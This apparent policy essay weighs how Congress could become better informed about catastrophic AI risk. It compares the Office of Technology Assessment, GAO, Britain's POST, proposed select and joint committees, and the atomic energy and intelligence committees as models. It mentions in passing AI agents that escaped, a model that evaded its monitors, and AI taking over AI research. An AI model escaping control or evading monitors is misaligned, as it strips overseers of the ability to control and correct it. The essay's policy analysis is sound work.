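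In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

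Lawmakers cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has good reason to stop employees from leaking trade secrets, and an evaluator cannot do its work if staff are afraid to answer questions. A committee could request the messages and the company's rules, and ask METR what it had agreed with OpenAI. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, METR and Congress may hear less from the remaining staff, and nobody will know how many warnings they withheld.

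Federal proposals differ in how well they would protect whistleblowers. The earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. The July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would go further than either by covering warnings about substantial dangers to public safety as well as violations, and by protecting employees who took them directly to Congress. Congress would still need people able to check what an employee told a senator in confidence.

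### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972, after members had felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts in disputes over supersonic airliners and missile defense. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. Committee chairs could request studies, often together with the senior member of the other party.

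For each major study, the staff assembled an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, including industry and its critics. The panel did not write the report or have to agree with it. The staff then sent drafts to many outside reviewers and had to consider their comments, so interested parties could correct errors but not veto conclusions. Before publication, the board checked that the office had followed its procedures. The final report set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending one.

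The OTA also studied catastrophic risks that nobody could test. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the office estimated that a large Soviet attack could kill between 70 million and 160 million Americans. It explained which assumptions produced the range, and warned that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those it estimated. A report on losing control of AI could help lawmakers if it handled uncertainty in the same way.

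The independence of the Office of Technology Assessment led to conflict. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, concluded in a paper for the office that a near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles was extremely unlikely. President Reagan had made such a defense a priority, and the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review the paper, and it stood by the paper after they supported it.

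The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised to cut its own spending, and the OTA cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its reports duplicated other agencies' work and came too late, since many took 18 months or more. Some Republicans defended it, including Representative Amo Houghton, who led an effort to save a smaller version, but the final budget paid only for closing it. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the office had survived for two decades by staying neutral between the parties. Its neutrality also meant that neither party had much to lose when the office closed.

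Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could bring the office back by funding it. The law lets the office's board issue subpoenas by majority vote, which would help when companies refuse to share test results. But an 18-month study of frontier AI would be out of date by the time it was published, so a revived office would have to publish short updates and say clearly when its earlier findings no longer held.

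### Who advises legislatures now

The Congressional Research Service has taken over part of the OTA's role. Its analysts write public reports on AI and answer members' questions in confidence, but they do not recommend policies. A member can ask them whether a company's claim fits the available research. They work mostly from published sources and have no special access to unreleased models, so they can seldom check claims about those models.

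The GAO has more power to investigate. It began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. It has a legal right to most federal agencies' records, so it could examine how CAISI tests models and whether the White House framework works. It has no general right to a private company's records. Its 2024 report on how companies train and test generative AI relied on published research and interviews with developers. In 2025 it found that companies generally weren't reporting details of the energy and water their AI used, but it could not make them provide those details.

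In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, recommended expanding these two agencies and adding a small advisory office instead of reviving the OTA. That would avoid duplication, but it would leave Congress with agencies that can compel the government, and not the companies, to share evidence.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) was founded in 1989, inspired partly by the OTA, and has outlasted it. A board of members from both Houses and outside scientists oversees it. POST is best known for its four-page briefings. Staff interview people in industry, government, universities and campaign groups, and outside experts then review the draft. POST published an introduction to AI in December 2023 and a briefing on AI policy the next month. It is cheaper and faster than the OTA was, and its work reaches all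 members at once, but it summarizes what others know. The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it answers to a minister, so members of Parliament see the results that the government decides to publish.

Congress also borrows experts. Several programs place scientists and engineers in congressional offices for a year or so, usually at no cost to the office because someone else pays them. Most of these fellows are useful because they can read a technical report and know whom to call about it. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the foundation Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. The fellows may have given excellent advice, but a senator who relies on one should still ask who pays the salary, as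 with a witness.

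## Would a select or joint committee on AI be better informed?

Outside scientists and federal auditors can help Congress only if some members have the time and motive to use their findings. Committees are supposed to supply those members, but no committee is dedicated to frontier AI.

### Fifteen committees share AI

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a guide for congressional staff that lists 15 committees with a share of AI, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. These are the shares that matter most for catastrophic risk:

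| Part of the subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards and testing | Commerce | Science |
| Export controls on chips | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| Federal courts and law enforcement | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence on foreign and other threats | Intelligence | Intelligence |

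House Energy and Commerce also oversees the Commerce Department, where all three leading frontier AI bills would put a regulator. Committee jurisdictions can produce odd results, such as a subcommittee on disaster management holding the Senate's hearing on OpenAI's escaped agents.

The Senate AI Working Group, which hosted the 2023 forums, wrote that one reason for working outside the committees was that AI does "not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, Schumer still expected each committee to contribute its own part, and he predicted in July 2023 that a package would follow within months.

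A committee has less reason to study a subject it shares with other committees. In the earlier example, a committee that wants a law 0.1 milder than the chamber does would put in up to 0.088 of effort under a closed rule, enough for a study that takes 0.07. Suppose the chamber is only 50% likely to take up this committee's bill rather than another's, and the committee's work is wasted otherwise. The committee would then put in at most 0.044, so it wouldn't do the study, and the chamber's loss would stay at 0.083 instead of falling to 0.015. The committee would have to be about 80% sure that the chamber would take up its bill before the study was worth doing.

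Existing committees show signs of giving AI little attention. At a hearing on 10 September 2025, eight months into that Congress, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on science said it was the subcommittee's first hearing of the Congress, according to the committee's record, *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026). But the full committee had questioned Sam Altman and other executives in May, so members had heard more than the subcommittee's calendar suggests.

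Dividing the subject among committees also has an advantage, because committees with different interests can check one another. A company that has won over one chair still has to deal with the others.

### What senators proposed in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the leaders of both parties asking for a Senate select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* describes a committee with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and the job of recommending legislation. Gallego cited Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's warning, and argued that Congress could act without first settling experts' disputes about timelines and probabilities.

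That is a fair reason to start work, but lawmakers can't use it to decide how strict a law should be. Gallego also wanted the committee to cover jobs, children, elections, civil rights, privacy and energy. A committee covering all of these could work for two years and spend very little of that time on the risk of losing control of AI.

Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call at the end of the month. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, who had led a House task force on AI, was pushing for a House select committee in February 2025, according to Axios (2025).

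After the November elections, the idea became part of the contest between Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland to lead the new Democratic majority. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for their plans. His letter suggests considering a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI while complementing existing committees (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Hickenlooper also hoped the committee would keep a constant spotlight on AI and position Democrats as the party Americans trust. Those aims favor a committee that holds many televised hearings, but not necessarily one that reads many documents.

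Van Hollen answered with a three-page letter on 22 November. He proposed a bipartisan joint committee to urgently examine whether to prohibit "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems making themselves or their successors more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026). He argued that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate and also called for bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026).

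The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, favored a hybrid, a joint select committee. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, it based its case on the danger of AI systems taking over AI research, which it considered too urgent for Congress to delay. A committee on that subject, which is much narrower than Gallego's, would be easier to staff, and members would find it harder to steer its hearings to other topics.

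### Why committee chairs might refuse

A new committee would take work from existing ones, some of which are trying to gain power. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs Senate Commerce until January, has been seeking the right to issue subpoenas without the senior Democrat's consent, according to the Future of Life Institute. The chair of Senate Homeland Security already has that right. Democrats about to take over committees could lose as much. Van Hollen's proposal challenged them as well as Schumer, whose spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working with the incoming chairs on an AI agenda for months.

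House leaders had made similar arrangements. In December 2025, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a party commission on AI and named Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce, among its leaders, according to the Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren (2025). Co-chair Ted Lieu promised Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026. Republican Majority Leader Steve Scalise planned to look to Energy and Commerce, the Miami Herald reported.

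Committee chairs have reasons besides self-interest to oppose a new committee. Their committees already have staff, draft bills and working relations with the agencies. A new committee would have to hire people and get them security clearances before it could learn classified information. Van Hollen's timetable partly supports this objection, because he wanted basic safety measures within the first 100 days, when a joint committee would barely have started work.

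The House had a similar dispute in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Pelosi created the committee but gave it no power over bills. Its chair, Ed Markey, also sat on Energy and Commerce, where he helped write the climate bill that the House passed in 2009, so the select committee's knowledge reached the bill through him. Republicans closed the select committee when they took the House in 2011.

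In early December 2026 neither chamber had created an AI committee. Senate Democrats chose Schumer as majority leader on 1 December, and Van Hollen got 12 votes (Lee 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). The vote is weak evidence of how much support a joint committee has, because senators were choosing between leaders after an election that brought calls for change (Jalonick and Cappelletti 2026, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*). Schumer could still adopt the idea, and committees were still making their plans for January.

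### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a joint committee nearly complete control over a new and dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear program, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five from each chamber belonging to the same party. It received all bills mainly about atomic energy and could report them to both chambers, a power no other permanent joint committee has had.

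The act also required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so the committee didn't have to know what to ask for, as it would have with a subpoena. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could count on using what they learned about reactors, because no rival committee would write the bill. This gave them a nearly ideal reason to specialize. Some stayed for decades, including Chet Holifield of California, who served from the committee's start until 1974. The committee also had its own staff with access to secrets. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it "probably the most powerful Congressional committee in the history of the nation".

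The committee sometimes shared its expertise with the public. In 1957 Holifield chaired public hearings on fallout from nuclear tests, where scientists who disagreed about the danger testified. The committee published a record of about 2,000 pages, which let citizens and other members of Congress read evidence that had been scattered among government laboratories.

The joint committee's right to be informed worked less well when the Commission had unfavorable information. In 1956 a group of power companies wanted to build the experimental Fermi reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's safety advisers wrote that there wasn't enough information to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site. The Commission withheld their report, and the joint committee learned of it after a dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, mentioned it to a House appropriations subcommittee. The Commission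 then offered to let the joint committee see the report if it kept the contents confidential. The committee refused, and the Commission approved construction anyway.

Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the safety advisers' reports on reactors to be public. Part of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted in 1966. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, describes the dispute. The case counts against relying on one well-informed committee, because the 18 members with a legal right to the facts depended on a leak through a committee that had no such right. But those members then used what they learned to make later evidence public.

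The most serious charge against the committee is that it became the industry's promoter. It pushed for reactors to be built faster than the Commission wanted. In 1956 it backed a bill ordering the government to build some itself, but the House rejected the bill. Several members came from states with large atomic facilities, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. The 1957 law that capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million is named after two members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage.

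When the law was due for renewal in the mid-1960s, scientists updated the study and found that the worst case could kill as many as 45,000 people. The Commission told the joint committee in general terms that the consequences could be greater than it had estimated in 1957, but it did not publish the new work, which came out only in 1973. Congress renewed the cap in 1965. The joint committee wanted reactors, so it had little reason to press for the higher estimate, and the rest of Congress didn't know the estimate existed.

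Critics had trouble getting a fair hearing. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a Commission-funded laboratory, argued that the permitted radiation dose would cause about 16,000 extra cancer deaths a year if everyone received it. They took the claim to Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on pollution before testifying to the joint committee, where Holifield was hostile. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated 3,000 to 15,000 deaths. It concluded that Gofman and Tamplin's figure was too high but that the permitted dose was needlessly large. Members who relied only on Holifield's view of the two men would have missed that they were partly right.

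Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), trace how nuclear power lost its protected position as more committees held hearings on it and the hearings became more critical. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a regulator and a research agency, partly because the Commission had both promoted and regulated the industry. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also lost two long-serving leaders, as Chet Holifield retired that year and John Pastore two years later. In 1977 the House took away the joint committee's power over bills, and Congress then abolished it and divided its work among several committees.

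The informational theory offers a reason for the timing. A committee's bias can grow even if its own views stay the same, because the chamber's views can change. In the 1950s most members wanted reactors, so a committee that strongly favored them suited the chamber. By the mid-1970s many members had doubts, while the committee's views had changed little. In the earlier example, a closed rule served the chamber well at a bias of 0.1 but gave it no benefit at 0.2. The theory implies that the chamber should take back the committee's power at that point. Congress took years to do so, perhaps because the committee held the evidence that its views no longer matched the chamber's.

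In 1946 the government owned the atomic bomb program, so requiring one agency to keep a committee informed covered almost all the facts. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold most of the facts about frontier AI. If a law required only federal agencies to keep a committee informed, the committee would get whatever the companies had chosen to tell those agencies.

### How much do members of the intelligence committees know?

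The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations had exposed illegal spying on Americans. The National Security Act now requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", the same words Congress had used in its atomic energy legislation.

Members have sometimes learned too little to judge what they heard. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a briefing on a secret surveillance program and could not discuss it with staff or lawyers. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". AI would make the problem worse, since few members could assess a model's test results without technical staff.

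The committee learned far more once it had documents and time to study them than it had from several years of briefings. Its staff spent more than five years investigating the CIA's interrogation program and reviewed over six million pages. Their report ran to about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary of around 500 pages in 2014. The committee concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The CIA disputed parts of the report, and most of the committee's Republicans dissented.

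Committee members can find it hard to pass on what they learn. Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but in 2011 he could only warn that people would be stunned if they knew how the government interpreted the law. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't say so, and the public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents.

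In 2011 the Justice Department wrote a letter describing the phone program for members of Congress to read before voting on whether to renew the law. The House intelligence committee offered briefings but did not share the letter with other representatives, so those elected the previous November voted without seeing it.

Members with access to secret information can also make claims that nobody can check. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model that an official later narrowed. He may have misunderstood the test despite his seat on the committee, or he may have been right but unable to prove it.

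### Comparing the designs

Van Hollen's committee and the think tank's could each resemble either joint committee in this table, depending on how Congress drafted them.

| | Members | Staff | Power over bills | Access to secrets | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing committees | One chamber each, many committees | Permanent, spread over many subjects | Full, for their part | Varies widely | Permanent |
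| Gallego's select committee | Senators, bipartisan leadership | New | Recommendations | Subpoenas | From January 2027, end open |
| Atomic energy | 9 senators, 9 representatives | Permanent, cleared | All bills on the subject, in both chambers | Legal right to be kept informed | 31 years |
| Deficit reduction, 2011 | 6 senators, 6 representatives, evenly split | Temporary | One bill, with a guaranteed vote and no amendments | Nothing special | Six months |
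| Intelligence | One chamber each | Permanent, cleared | Full, for their part | Legal right to be kept informed | Permanent |

The theory predicts that the existing committees will have shallow knowledge but provide many independent checks. Giving one of them the lead on frontier AI would strengthen its incentive to study the subject without creating a new body, but the committee chairs would argue over the change.

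Gallego's select committee would have reason to investigate but less reason to master the details of a law, because another committee would write the bill. Without power over bills, its members would probably also make more speeches, if Park's reasoning about House hearings carries over. The House task force that Obernolte led had 24 members and published 89 recommendations in December 2024, but Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. Subpoena power would make Gallego's committee more useful than the task force, though shared leadership might let one party block a subpoena. Members who also sat on Commerce, Homeland Security and Intelligence could carry its findings into bills, as Markey could with his two seats.

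A joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy should learn the most, because its members would know their work would influence legislation and could use what they learned for many years. The theory also predicts that such a committee would do the most damage if it leaned too far to one side. Congress could reduce that danger by leaving other committees free to hold hearings and call the same witnesses, and by requiring the joint committee to publish the test results behind its bills, with dangerous details removed. Members with AI companies or data centers in their states or districts would want to join, as would members who fear extinction, so party leaders would have to ask candidates about both local interests and fears of extinction.

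The 2011 committee had the strongest version of a closed rule. If a majority of its 12 members had agreed on a plan to cut the deficit, both chambers would have had to vote on it unchanged. They couldn't agree, and automatic spending cuts followed. A guaranteed vote gives members a reason to learn, but an even split between parties lets either side stop the bill. Six months is also too short to build expertise that Congress lacks. A joint select committee on automated AI research with that design would be better suited to choosing among existing bills than to finding out how dangerous the research is.

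A committee modeled on the intelligence committees would probably learn more than it could share with the rest of the chamber. Some secrecy about frontier AI is unavoidable, because a test that shows how a model helps build a weapon could itself serve as a guide. But members who can't see the evidence have to take the committee's word for it, so they are again guessing at an adviser's motives and discounting its advice accordingly. The committee could still publish the finding that a model evaded its monitors without revealing how, since the finding needs much less protection than the method.

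Each design also needs a different majority. The House can create a select committee by a simple majority. Opponents can usually hold up a Senate resolution unless 60 senators agree to end debate, and Hickenlooper's letter put the Democrats at no more than 56, so Gallego would need Republicans. A joint committee needs the approval of both chambers. A binding right to information, like the one in the 1946 act, needs a law, which requires either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The design most likely to inform Congress is therefore the hardest to create in 2027, unless its supporters attach it to a bill the president wants to sign.
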